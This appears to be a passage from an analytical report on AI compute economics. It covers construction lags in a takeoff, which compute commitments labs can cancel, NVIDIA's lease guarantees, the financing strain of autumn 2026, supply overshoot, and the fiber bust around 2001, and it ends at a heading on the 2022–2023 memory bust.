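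| Length of takeoff | Running at the start | From the pipeline | Rented from others | Ordered during the takeoff | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 GW | 2.1 GW | 3 GW | 0 | 10 GW |
| 18 months | 5 GW | 9.1 GW | 3 GW | 0 | 17 GW |
| 5 years | 5 GW | 15 GW | 3 GW | 61 GW | 84 GW |

In the six-month takeoff, the lab gets more compute from other users than from its own pipeline. This rented compute doesn't add to the world's total, which grows only through projects that companies had already started. A model of such a takeoff needs a good estimate of how much compute the leading lab could take over, including by buying a competitor or outbidding ordinary customers.

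In the 18-month takeoff, the pipeline is the main source of growth, and its delivery dates matter as well as its size. In Gan's model, this takeoff reaches the halfway point in capability only after about 15 months, so half the progress happens in the last three. A large data center due to open in month 14 could contribute to that half, but if it slipped by five months, it would open after the takeoff had ended.

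Revenue earned during the takeoff pays for much of the compute only in the five-year case. Orders from the first three years arrive before the end and supply almost three-quarters of the final total. The 61 gigawatts are available only if suppliers can deliver them, so the chip ceiling matters much more than in the shorter takeoffs. Gan also tests a 36-month takeoff, in which orders from the first 12 months would arrive in time with a two-year lag.

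The compute available at the start can matter even in a long takeoff. Burtsev considers a scenario in which about 12 years pass between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. He assumes the compute needed rises 100-fold over this period and infrastructure grows 25% a year. If there is eight times as much compute as AGI requires when AI research has advanced far enough to build it, compute never limits progress. If there is only twice as much as AGI requires, compute becomes a limit before superintelligence, and if there is only three-quarters of what AGI requires, the shortage delays AGI too. The figures are illustrative, and infrastructure growth in his scenarios doesn't depend on revenue.

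### Whether investors will order in advance

Investors might expect a takeoff and pay for the compute before it begins, rather than waiting for revenue. If the lab in the example had planned for fourfold annual growth instead of doubling, its pipeline would deliver 35 gigawatts during the 18-month takeoff instead of 9.1.

The lab would have difficulty paying for the compute if the takeoff didn't happen on time. After 18 months, it would have about 26 gigawatts more than under its original plan, which would cost an extra $310 billion a year at $12 billion per gigawatt. Investors would have to accept this risk before seeing the AI systems that were supposed to justify it.

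*Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014) finds that a longer construction time brings the investment decision forward if expected growth is strong enough, while greater uncertainty always postpones it. Both effects apply to AI, where buyers expect very fast growth but disagree about how fast.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports the objection. TSMC and the labs committed money before the revenue arrived, but Amodei limited Anthropic's orders to what he thought it could afford, even though he believed very capable AI might be close. It seems reasonable to assume that buyers will prepare for the growth they consider likely and can finance, but not for the fastest takeoff they can imagine. The surprise is then smaller than if they had ordered only for current revenue, but it still takes the full lag to correct.

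### Whether AI will shorten construction

A fixed two-year lag may also be wrong because advanced AI could help people build faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI will eventually make physical production grow very rapidly, which would increase the supply of energy and compute. It estimates that in the first stage, when AI directs human workers, more productive workers, better-run organizations and a larger manual workforce could together raise physical output about tenfold. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US data on trade between industries to estimate that physical output would double about once a year in a fully automated economy.

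These estimates are of how much the economy could produce, not how soon an order would arrive. Ten times as many construction crews could build ten times as many data centers without finishing any sooner. A yearly doubling of all physical output would be extraordinary, but the supply of AI chips has recently grown faster than that from a much smaller base. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start after AI progress has accelerated and to be slower at first, so the largest gains might come too late to affect a short takeoff.

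*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that chip factories would be especially hard to speed up. AI could take over engineering and planning, and train technicians quickly. But the machines that print the finest circuits have lead times of 12 to 18 months, and their specialized parts come from suppliers with their own limits. Concrete has to cure, and equipment has to pass long tests. Engineers also have to run real wafers through thousands of steps to find out why some chips fail. Better analysis could reduce the trials needed, but each would still take time. The argument assumes no humanoid robots, and it is weaker for data centers, where permits and planning cause more of the delay.

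The effect on a takeoff depends on when the improvement comes. Suppose that six months into the 18-month takeoff, AI cuts the lag for new orders from two years to one. Capacity ordered that day would arrive just as the takeoff ended. Speeding up projects already under way would help more. If AI also halved the time they had left, everything in the lab's original pipeline would arrive by month 15, and the 5 gigawatts ordered in the first six months of the takeoff would arrive by month 18. The lab would finish the takeoff with 28 gigawatts instead of 17.

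In a five-year takeoff, faster construction would have time to affect new orders too. If buyers order according to current revenue, cutting the lag from two years to one raises annual growth from 1.6-fold to 1.8-fold. Faster construction helps less if chip supply is the limit, unless AI also makes chip factories or their equipment faster to build.

### Assumptions to report

Two modelers can both assume "a two-year lag" and get very different results. To make their models comparable, they should report the following:

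| Assumption | What to specify |
|---|---|
| Compute | Whether it means gigawatts, dollars or computing power, and how fast chips improve |
| Scope | One lab or the whole world |
| Lag | Which events it starts and ends with, its average length and how it spreads over stages |
| Ordering rule | What buyers forecast, how large their errors are and how much of the expected growth they order for |
| Starting pipeline | How much compute is on order, when it arrives and how many announced projects the modeler counts |
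| Supply | Separate limits for chips and power, how suppliers respond and whether unfilled orders wait |
| Retirement | A constant loss rate or a fixed lifetime |
| Financing | How much of the spending comes from revenue and how much from investors or lenders |
| Effect of AI on construction | Which steps become faster, when this starts and whether it helps projects already under way |

A modeler should also run the model once with no lag and once with all new orders blocked after the first day. If removing the lag barely changes the result, the modeler can leave it out. If blocking new orders changes little, revenue during the takeoff is unimportant and the modeler should focus mostly on the starting pipeline.

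## Which commitments remain if revenue falls short

A lab can drop an announced plan at little cost, but it usually has to pay for delivered compute even if the compute goes unused. If revenue stalls, the lab's compute bill can therefore keep rising for one to three years as suppliers deliver the capacity it ordered when it expected to grow.

### What a buyer can stop at each stage

Headline totals of AI commitments combine plans a company could cancel immediately with payments it will owe for 20 years. The table sorts the commitments roughly by how hard they are to stop.

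| Stage | What the buyer can usually do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced plan | Drop it | $500 billion that financial firms may raise for NVIDIA's customers |
| Option on land or power | Let it lapse | NVIDIA's option to support another 3.8 gigawatts in Ohio |
| Chip order | Delay or cancel if the seller agrees | Orders from cloud companies to NVIDIA |
| Building under construction | Leave if the developer misses a deadline | Anthropic's $45 billion agreement with Nscale |
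| Signed lease | Find another tenant to take it over | NVIDIA's 15-year leases for its partners |
| Delivered capacity | Pay, unless the contract allows short notice | Most of Anthropic's compute |

In August 2026, Jensen Huang collected $500 billion in pledges from six firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs. *500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes the pledges as statements of intent that don't oblige the firms to provide anything. No money had arrived by November.

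Chip orders are harder to judge because companies rarely publish the cancellation terms. A seller loses little by letting a customer cancel during a shortage, since another will take the chips. But most buyers would want to cancel when demand is falling, and the seller then has a strong reason to insist on payment.

A tenant can't leave a lease on an unfinished building just because its sales are disappointing, but it may be able to leave if the building is late. Hindustan Times, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic can leave its deal with Nscale if the neocloud misses its deadlines for financing or delivery. The construction delays described earlier could therefore release some labs from orders they no longer want.

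A supplier's backlog is not guaranteed revenue. CoreWeave (2026) reported a backlog of $132.5 billion at the end of September, all of it conditional on delivering the service. Of the 4.6 gigawatts of power it had contracted, 1.7 were in use, so it still had to bring most of its capacity online.

A tenant that no longer needs a lease can look for someone to take it over. NVIDIA has signed leases of about 15 years that it expects to pass on to other companies, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. If nobody takes them, NVIDIA will owe about $20 billion itself.

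Commitments to pay for capacity that has already been delivered are the hardest to get out of. Among Anthropic's large contracts, its rental from SpaceX is an exception because either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

### Why the bill starts at delivery

A customer with a take-or-pay contract normally starts paying when the supplier hands over working capacity. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* puts construction of a gigawatt-scale data center at 24 to 36 months, so many contracts signed in 2025 and 2026 will produce their first large bills in 2027 and 2028. If the building is already finished, the chips can arrive in about a year, and payments start sooner.

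This timing suits both sides. The lab doesn't pay rent before the computing capacity is built, and it expects to have more revenue by the time payments start. The supplier can repay its construction loan out of the rent, and it has a reason to finish on time because each month of delay costs it a month's rent.

NVIDIA, which also rents data centers for its own research, had $25 billion of such leases in July 2026 that had not yet started. Of that, $2 billion was due by January 2029 and $20 billion after January 2031.

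Some customers pay in advance. In November, CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the next three months. A customer that does so owes less later but may struggle to get the money back if its plans change.

A lab that has just signed large contracts for compute can look financially healthy until the compute arrives, and by then it is too late to order less.

### The bill when revenue stops growing

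Suppose a lab has $10 billion in annual revenue and spends 60% of it on compute. It has ordered enough compute to double its capacity at the start of each of the next two years, and the cost per unit of compute doesn't change. Compute would still cost 60% of revenue if revenue also doubled each year, but revenue stays at $10 billion.

| | Bill if nothing is canceled | Share of revenue | Bill if half the additions are canceled | Share of revenue |
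|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | $6 billion | 60% | $6 billion | 60% |
| First year | $12 billion | 120% | $12 billion | 120% |
| Second year | $24 billion | 240% | $15 billion | 150% |

The orders add an amount equal to the lab's original capacity in the first year and twice that amount in the second. Canceling half of these additions leaves the lab with 2.5 times its original capacity, and 2.5 times 60% is 150%. The table assumes that the first year's capacity is too close to completion to stop, so the lab has to cancel three-quarters of the second year's additions to cancel half of the total.

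Without cancellations, the lab owes $36 billion over the two years and takes in $20 billion, so it needs $16 billion from elsewhere even before paying salaries. The cancellations reduce that gap to $7 billion.

Subletting can help as much as canceling. If the lab kept only its original capacity and rented out the rest for half its cost, it would recover $9 billion in the second year, and its net bill would again be 150% of revenue. But if other labs were trying to sublet at the same time, it might recover much less.

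The lab could run short of money even if its revenue kept growing. If revenue grew 50% a year instead of doubling, the full bill would reach 107% of revenue in the second year. The same problem led Amodei to order less compute than he thought Anthropic might need.

OpenAI's position may be similar. Gradient Flow cites another article's estimate that OpenAI's committed compute will cost more than twice its revenue at the peak in 2027, even if revenue follows the company's own plan. By that estimate, the uncovered cost would total about $375 billion from 2026 to 2030, and OpenAI would run out of cash in the first quarter of 2027 without new funding. These are an outsider's calculations, not figures from a filing, and they depend on which of OpenAI's announced deals count as commitments.

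### Who bears the loss

The lab's shareholders lose money first, because the lab has to use its cash to pay its suppliers. Anthropic raised enough in 2026 to cover a large shortfall for a while. According to Gradient Flow, a lab with less cash can raise more capital, renegotiate its contracts or sublet computing capacity. Raising capital moves the risk to new investors. If the lab renegotiates, the supplier takes some of the loss, even if the companies describe the change as a new schedule.

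Contracts can change for reasons other than financial distress. Cipher's schedule for Anthropic's site in Texas, for example, changed partly because the design did. In return for more time, Cipher agreed to pay the first $359 million of any cost overruns.

Neoclouds are more exposed than most suppliers because they have borrowed heavily and have no other large business. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had $94 of operating expenses and $23 of interest for every $100 of revenue, and it lost $709 million (RTTNews, *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss*, 2026). Much of the operating expense was depreciation, which spreads the cost of earlier purchases over several years and doesn't use new cash. Excluding depreciation and a few smaller items, CoreWeave had about $62 of every $100 left before interest and $39 after it.

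If its other costs stayed the same, CoreWeave's revenue could fall by almost 40% and the company could still pay interest out of its operations. But after a fall that large, it would have nothing left to repay loans or finish new sites. The margin is shrinking, since CoreWeave expects interest to rise from $846 million in the third quarter to $1.05–1.15 billion in the fourth.

Hyperscalers have other income and can use spare chips in their own products. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) expect large companies with several sources of revenue to survive a fall in demand better than independent labs. The large companies' profit margins could still shrink a lot, because scarcity helps keep them high.

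Lenders lose money if the borrower can't pay and the building or chips are worth less than the loan. A guarantor takes on some or all of this loss. Broadcom guaranteed about 85% of a $35 billion deal for Anthropic, whereas Huang wanted NVIDIA to cover at most 25% of a project's cost. If a $10 billion project lost $4 billion of its value, a 25% guarantee could cover $2.5 billion of the loss and an 85% guarantee could cover all of it.

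Chip suppliers mostly lose future sales, because customers pay for chips soon after delivery. NVIDIA's customers owed it $81 billion in late October, less than one quarter's revenue. But NVIDIA has to pay its own suppliers $203 billion in fiscal 2028. If its customers canceled, it would have to sell the parts in other products, renegotiate or take the loss.

Several chipmakers may be relying on the same customers. Sam Altman has warned, according to Fakti.bg, that suppliers are planning production assuming OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others will buy huge volumes from each of them. The labs can deploy only so many chips, so some suppliers could be left with unsold capacity even if the labs grow as planned. C.C. Wei had the same worry when he said his customers' forecasts added up to too much.

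### NVIDIA's guarantees

NVIDIA's largest guarantee supports the Portsmouth campus in Ohio, where SB Energy is developing 4.25 gigawatts in nine buildings that OpenAI will rent for 20 years. In August 2026 NVIDIA agreed to cover up to $105 billion if OpenAI fails to meet its obligations. Guarantees for neoclouds' leases brought the total to $108.5 billion, a figure Fortune (2026) also reported. By November the maximum had risen to $118 billion, so the guarantees outside Ohio grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months.

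NVIDIA's exposure is unlikely to reach the $105 billion maximum soon. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) explains that each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready. NVIDIA expects the first to start in fiscal 2029, which begins at the end of January 2028. Its exposure then rises with each new building and falls as OpenAI pays rent. NVIDIA said in November that it had not paid anything under its guarantees.

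Perera (2026), in *Who Pays First*, reads the guarantee for the first building, which SB Energy filed with the US securities regulator. Before NVIDIA makes a main payment, the following has to happen:

1. SB Energy completes the building.
2. OpenAI defaults in one of the ways the guarantee covers.
3. OpenAI receives notice and fails to correct the default in the time the lease allows.
4. NVIDIA checks the claim, and may choose a different remedy.

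If OpenAI's revenue stalled in 2027, NVIDIA would owe nothing at first. SB Energy and its lenders would have partly finished buildings, and a guarantee would not take effect for any building that SB Energy never completed. SB Energy needs $174 billion to meet its commitments, according to Hindustan Times.

The guarantee might not protect the building's owner either. Perera points out that the landlord can sell a building and keep the right to any payments from NVIDIA if the buyer agrees in writing. The buyer's bank would then be lending against a building whose tenant could default without NVIDIA compensating the new owner. The filings don't mention any landlord having done this.

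NVIDIA is exposed in other ways. It paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy, and it has promised neoclouds $32 billion through minimum-revenue and similar agreements. These agreements take effect only after the neocloud has secured financing and the capacity is ready. In August, NVIDIA planned to support the credit of a second lab, which it didn't name, for nearly 2 gigawatts of capacity.

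NVIDIA's net income was $65 billion in the quarter to October, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, it could pay the maximum on all its guarantees from less than six months of profit. But a shortfall that triggered the guarantees would probably reduce NVIDIA's profit as well, so paying them could take longer.

### Whether other customers could use the chips

NVIDIA considers its risk limited because other customers could use a lab's chips, but its Ohio guarantee covers land, power and buildings rather than chips. The guarantee is about $25 billion per gigawatt, close to NVIDIA's estimate of $20 billion for everything except its own equipment. NVIDIA would therefore need a new tenant for the site, and with few exceptions that tenant would have to use NVIDIA chips.

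NVIDIA's own forecasts give a rough test of the claim for new chips. In August its customers' plans implied sales of about $840 billion in fiscal 2028. NVIDIA now expects to deliver about $735 billion, which leaves about $105 billion of demand unmet. (It is a coincidence that this equals the Ohio guarantee.)

If a single lab canceled $60 billion of orders, the customers still waiting could take all of those chips. The shortage would ease, and NVIDIA's sales might hardly change. Rental prices in the autumn were also evidence of a shortage. CoreWeave said rents for two older generations of NVIDIA chips had risen 30–50% in a quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

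NVIDIA expects the labs it supports with its balance sheet to bring in about a quarter of its business, or $184 billion. If revenue fell short at all of these labs and they stopped buying, the unmet demand could absorb at most $105 billion, leaving at least $79 billion of chips without a buyer. The actual surplus would be larger, because some of the unmet demand comes from these same labs. Cloud companies would probably cut their orders too, since they rent computing capacity to the labs.

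The chips would still work, and some customers would use them at a low enough price. Carpinelli and colleagues note that older chips can move to less demanding tasks and so stay valuable after newer chips surpass them. But the owner's debt payments don't fall when customers pay less to use the chips. Finding another user therefore protects lenders and guarantors only if that user pays nearly as much as the first.

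### The financing strain of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, raising money for data centers became much harder. The companies that depended most on borrowing suffered first:

- CoreWeave's shares lost almost 25% in one week of October and close to 40% in the month before its results on 10 November.
- One of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which have no particular building or chips behind them, fell to a price that signaled serious doubt about repayment.
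- A $1.1 billion bond for a data center site in Virginia lost about 5% within three weeks of its sale.
- SB Energy and the Australian neocloud Firmus delayed or shelved plans to list their shares, and OpenAI postponed its own listing.
- Shares in IREN, another neocloud, fell 42% in a month, Fakti.bg reports.

CoreWeave's finance chief said it would issue no more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates. Nebius, another neocloud, had raised only about 20% of the $250 billion it needed for its planned 5 gigawatts. Apollo's chief executive, Marc Rowan, said many neoclouds would have trouble raising money without NVIDIA's guarantees, and investors were asking NVIDIA to guarantee more than 25%.

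This is strong evidence of financing trouble but weak evidence that AI revenue was falling short. Bond yields had risen across the market, which makes long projects more expensive and gives investors a safer alternative to AI shares. Late projects and cost overruns also worried lenders, regardless of demand for AI. CoreWeave was planning to spend $37–39 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $13 billion, and its debt stood near $47 billion. A company in that position can run short of money even while its sales are growing quickly.

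Sales were growing quickly at CoreWeave and NVIDIA. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier, and its backlog had risen from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months. NVIDIA reported that its quarterly revenue had grown 103%. Investors were still willing to finance Anthropic, and bought its new shares in November.

AI revenue could be weak even while sales of chips and cloud capacity are high, because those sales depend on orders that labs placed earlier. They could stay high for a year or more after the labs' own growth had slowed. Rental prices for chips already running respond much faster, and they were rising in the autumn. The main evidence of weak revenue is OpenAI's two months without growth.

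Financing strain can reduce the pipeline of new data centers even if AI revenue keeps growing. A neocloud that can't borrow can't finish its data centers, and its customers may then be free to leave. For example, if Nscale missed its financing deadline, Anthropic could cancel up to $45 billion of commitments even if its own sales hadn't fallen, but it would then have to find the compute elsewhere.

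### Whether a data center pays for itself in a year

A revenue stall is much less risky for owners who recover their money quickly. In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy estimated that an AI data center pays for itself in about a year.

Carpinelli and colleagues considered a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The rack itself costs $3 million, and its share of the land, building, power equipment and cooling brings the total to $4.5 million. Running it costs about $190,000 a year. In October 2025, three cloud companies were charging between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent such a rack on demand, without a long contract. If the rack were fully used, those prices would repay the investment in five to eight months. They estimated that repayment would take about a year, with a considerable margin of error, because they couldn't measure idle time, failed chips,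 software costs or the discounts on long contracts.

Those discounts could change the result completely. If $p$ is the rent in dollars per chip per hour and $u$ is the share of hours that customers pay for, then with costs in millions of dollars:

$$\text{payback in years}=\frac{4.5}{0.63\,p\,u-0.19}$$

The 0.63 is how many million chip-hours 72 chips can provide in a year. The table starts with the lowest of the three on-demand prices, about $10.50 an hour per chip. Anthropic pays SpaceX about half that per chip. An H100, which is an older chip, rented for $2.40 an hour in May 2025.

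| Rent per chip per hour | Payback with full use | Payback with 60% use |
|---|---|---|
| $10.50 | 8 months | 14 months |
| $5.30 | 17 months | 2.5 years |
| $2.40 | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |

A one-year payback is therefore possible at on-demand prices, but large customers with long contracts probably pay much less. CoreWeave's accounts suggest a slower payback. Its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were running at about $9 billion a year, and its debt was $47 billion. Even if half of that debt had paid for unfinished sites, covering the other half would take more than two and a half years of these earnings.

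The estimate also counts rent as the return, regardless of where the tenant's money comes from. When the tenant is a lab that spends more than it earns, the lab's investors fund part of the rent. The owner may then recover its costs quickly even if AI customers have not paid enough to cover them.

Rents fall when there is more spare compute, so racks take longer to pay for themselves when owners most need a short payback. Suppose rents are $5.30 until the end of 2027 and then fall to $2.40. A fully used rack that opened in January 2026 would pay for itself by the middle of 2027. An identical rack that opened in January 2028 would take until the middle of 2031, or the middle of 2033 if it were idle for a third of its hours.

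## What a revenue stall would do to compute and AI progress

If AI revenue stopped growing, compute would probably keep growing for one to three years, because suppliers would still be delivering what companies had already ordered. Labs could use much of the extra compute for research, so AI progress might speed up before it slowed down, but somebody would have to keep paying for the compute.

### Four kinds of stall

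Revenue can grow more slowly than buyers expected, stop growing, or fall. Investors and lenders can also stop funding a company even while its revenue grows quickly. Each of these events affects compute differently.

Suppose the AI industry has 10 gigawatts of computing capacity at the start of 2027 and its revenue has been doubling every year. Buyers have ordered enough to reach 20 gigawatts by the start of 2028 and 40 by the start of 2029. Just after they place the last of these orders, revenue growth changes. From then on, they order exactly what they will need, and each order takes two years to arrive. Nobody cancels an order, and no chips wear out.

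| Start of year | Revenue keeps doubling | Growth slows to 50% | Revenue stays flat | Finance stops, revenue keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 2028 | 20 GW | 20 GW | 20 GW | 20 GW |
| 2029 | 40 GW | 40 GW | 40 GW | 20 GW |
| 2030 | 80 GW | 40 GW | 40 GW | 20 GW |
| 2031 | 160 GW | 51 GW | 40 GW | 20 GW |

If revenue growth slows to 50%, customers need about 23 gigawatts in 2029 and 34 in 2030, so the 40 gigawatts already on order are enough for both years. The industry adds 20 gigawatts in 2029, none in 2030 and 11 in 2031, even though revenue rises every year.

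If revenue stays flat, by 2029 the industry has four times the compute its customers need, and it adds no more until old chips wear out. Falling revenue would produce the same figures as flat revenue if suppliers delivered every order. In practice, companies would have less money to pay for the deliveries, so they would cancel more orders and some would go bankrupt.

Losing outside finance affects compute sooner. The last column assumes that suppliers had paid for the chips due in 2028 but not for those due in 2029. Builders buy chips late, so a project can have land, power and a building but no money for the chips, which are the most expensive part. Growing revenue would pay for some of the missing chips, but the table does not include this effect.

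Companies in the supply chain might not all lose funding at the same time. After NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, the trader Joe Saluzzi asked whether smaller companies would lose their funding if the "Bank of AI" had to step back (Financial Express, *Global AI stocks tumble*). Several neoclouds' shares fell that day (The Straits Times, *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO’s exit deepens sector sell-off*). A week later, Anthropic's new shares closed about 17% above their offer price while the wider market fell (Semblen, *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*).

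### Cheaper compute finds more users

Owners of idle chips would lower their rents. By the Bank of Italy economists' figures, running a chip costs about $0.30 an hour, far less than the $2.40 an hour that an H100 rented for in May 2025. Most owners would accept a very low rent rather than switch off working chips, even if the rent didn't cover their debts.

Labs with spare compute could lift their usage limits or cut their prices, and customers would use more. This could use up the surplus without increasing anyone's revenue. For example, if a lab halves its prices and its customers use twice as much, its revenue stays the same while the compute that serves them doubles.

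Total computing power could also keep rising after companies stopped adding gigawatts of data center capacity. A company that replaces worn-out chips with newer ones gets more computing from the same building and power connection.

### How research compute could rise sevenfold

Suppose a lab uses half of its compute to serve customers and half for research, and has ordered enough to double its total in each of the next two years. If customer demand then stops growing, all the new compute can go to research.

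If the lab starts with 1 unit of compute, customers use 0.5 and research uses 0.5. When the total has quadrupled to 4 units, customers still use 0.5 and research gets 3.5, seven times as much as before. If the lab cancels half of the 3 units it had on order, its total reaches 2.5 and research gets 2, four times as much as at the start. The table compares these cases with a lab whose sales and compute keep doubling and which keeps using half of its compute for research.

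| Years after the stall | Research compute without a stall | Stall, every order delivered | Stall, half the additions canceled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

If all its orders are delivered, the lab whose sales stall has more research compute for two years than it would have had if sales had kept growing. By the fourth year, it has less than half of what it would have had.

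In general, if customers use a share $u$ of the lab's compute at the start and the total then grows by a factor $m$, research compute grows by:

$$\frac{m-u}{1-u}$$

A lab that already uses much of its compute for research gains proportionally less. Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute for customers in the first half of 2026, so if its total compute quadrupled while customer demand stayed flat, its researchers would have at most about five times as much.

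These figures assume that the lab keeps paying its bills, which reached 240% of revenue by the second year in the earlier example, and that serving customers doesn't become more efficient. If the lab halved the compute it needed per answer, customers would use 0.25 units and research would get 3.75, or 7.5 times as much.

### What the extra research compute would achieve

Whitfill and colleagues' model gives one estimate by linking AI progress to growth in research compute, which includes training and experiments but not serving customers. In their data for OpenAI, research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If that continued, seven times the research compute would eventually make the time horizon about seven times as long. Without a stall, the same lab would have reached only a fourfold increase by then.

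The long-run formula gives no progress after the last delivery, because the lab's research compute has stopped growing. This is too pessimistic for the first few years, because in the equation behind the formula, researchers with constant compute keep improving algorithms, though more and more slowly.

The acceleration might also be less than sevenfold. If a lab needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, as Gan assumes, seven times the compute makes research about 2.6 times as fast. In one version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress also depends partly on the number of researchers. A lab that was losing money might stop hiring, or lose staff who no longer expected their shares to be worth much.

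Not every lab would use the new capacity for research. A lab short of cash could sublet it, and if it sublet all of it, its research compute would not grow. The choice depends on whether investors think a better model would restart revenue growth.

Losing outside finance would have nearly the opposite effect of flat demand. Suppose the lab's total compute stops growing at 2 units while customer demand keeps doubling, from 0.5 units to 1 and then 2. In the second year, serving every customer would leave no compute for research. The lab could raise prices or limit usage to keep some compute for its next model, but it would give up revenue when it most needed money.

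### Where the compute goes after a bankruptcy

If a lab couldn't pay for its computing capacity and went bankrupt, US law would generally let it reject its leases and service contracts, and the capacity would go back to its owner. A hyperscaler might use the returned chips to train its own models, which would move research from one company to another. It might instead use them for advertising or rent them to ordinary businesses, which would leave the world with less research compute even if every chip kept running.

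The transfer would also stop training runs and force researchers to find new employers with enough compute for their experiments. Unfinished sites are less certain to find a new user, because someone would first have to pay to complete them.

### Why supply overshoots

One cause of overshooting is what economists call the cobweb cycle. When a product is scarce, its price rises and producers decide to make more. The new output takes time to arrive, so the price stays high and producers keep expanding. Then everyone's output arrives together and the price falls too low to justify the investment. Producers cut back, which causes the next shortage.

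Let $p^*$ be the price at which supply equals demand and $p_t$ the price when producers make their decisions. If producers assume that today's price will last, and supply and demand are straight lines, the price when their output arrives is:

$$p_{t+1}-p^*=-\frac{d}{b}\,(p_t-p^*)$$

Here $d$ measures how strongly producers respond to the price and $b$ measures how strongly customers do. If $d/b$ is 0.8, a price 50% above $p^*$ is followed by one 40% below it and then one 32% above. If $d/b$ is greater than 1, the swings grow. When output takes two years to respond, a full cycle takes four years.

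Memory chips fit this description well. The semiconductor analyst Jim Handy says in The Korea Times' *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (2026) that memory makers set their production according to demand projections from two years earlier. Demand then exceeded those projections, which caused the shortage of 2026. Many Korean analysts worry that new production will push prices down, but Handy is more worried that hyperscalers will cut their spending. When that happens, he expects memory makers' gross margins to fall from above 80% to near zero within about two quarters, though he doesn't claim to know when the cuts will come.

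In a bullwhip effect, orders swing more than final demand does, and the swings get larger further up the supply chain. When revenue growth slowed from 100% to 50% in the example above, annual additions of computing capacity fell from 20 gigawatts to none. A chipmaker that had expected orders for 40 gigawatts in 2030 would receive none, so it would have no reason to buy machines for another factory.

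Duplicate orders make the swings worse. During a shortage, a buyer that needs 10 gigawatts might order 10 from each of two suppliers, planning to cancel whichever would arrive later. If its needs then halve to 5, its orders fall by 75%, from 20 to 5.

Both effects are weaker when producers are cautious. TSMC plans for less than the sum of its customers' forecasts, which reduces the overshoot but prolongs the shortage. Contracts that a buyer can't cancel also discourage duplicate orders.

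### Altman's warning to chip suppliers

Suppliers can also overestimate demand if they all count on the same few labs. According to Dobler (2026), in *Altman warnt Samsung vor doppelt gezählter KI-Nachfrage*, Sam Altman reportedly warned Samsung executives that suppliers were counting some of the AI demand for memory twice. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that he met about 50 of them in early November 2026.

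Altman explained the remark on 16 November in an on-stage interview with Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor. According to the transcript in 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), he said that AI chips long had essentially one supplier, so anyone planning wafer production could get a reasonable estimate of total demand by asking the labs how much they wanted. Now several suppliers may each be counting on the same purchases.

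Suppose a lab needs 10 gigawatts of chips and three chip companies each expect to sell it 6. Each forecast is plausible by itself, but all three companies buy memory from the same manufacturers, which therefore see demand for 18 gigawatts. If the manufacturers build capacity for 18, they will have 8 gigawatts' worth too much, even though the lab bought everything it planned to and nobody placed a duplicate order.

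Altman did not predict a stall. He told Albergotti that the data center buildout was solid, and *Heroes have flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also dismissed the idea that investors were running out of money for AI companies. According to *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026), he was concerned about whether supply would match demand over shorter periods. Double counting would still make a stall worse, because suppliers would already have built too much by the time it began.

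Altman's incentives are mixed. Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026) reports that he has urged the industry for years to expand memory production, and telling suppliers that they overestimate demand works against that goal. But suppliers who fear a glut may accept lower prices, which would help OpenAI. Altman gave no figures, so the amount of double counting is unknown. C.C. Wei's similar remark in July makes it more likely that double counting is a real problem, since he was speaking as a supplier.

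### The fiber bust around 2001

In the late 1990s, US telecommunications companies built fiber-optic networks because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that traffic had grown about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996 but had since returned to doubling once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at WorldCom's rate, but eightfold if it doubled yearly. The carriers mistakenly extrapolated a growth rate that had been real for two years.

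National networks took years to build. Level 3, one of the new carriers, needed about three years for its 16,000-mile US network. Annual investment by US network companies peaked at nearly $120 billion in 2000 and was only about half that in 2003, according to USTelecom, an industry group. Under 5% of installed long-distance fiber was in use, according to estimates from the time. That figure exaggerates the waste, because extra strands cost little once a trench is open, and carriers add the expensive electronics only when they start using a strand.

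Global Crossing, which had built a fiber network across several continents, went bankrupt in January 2002. Singapore Technologies Telemedia later bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million. The network kept carrying traffic, but investors lost most of their money.

Traffic filled much of the unused fiber over the following decade, but in 2022 investment was still below its 2000 level, even before adjusting for inflation.

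### The memory bust of 2022–2023

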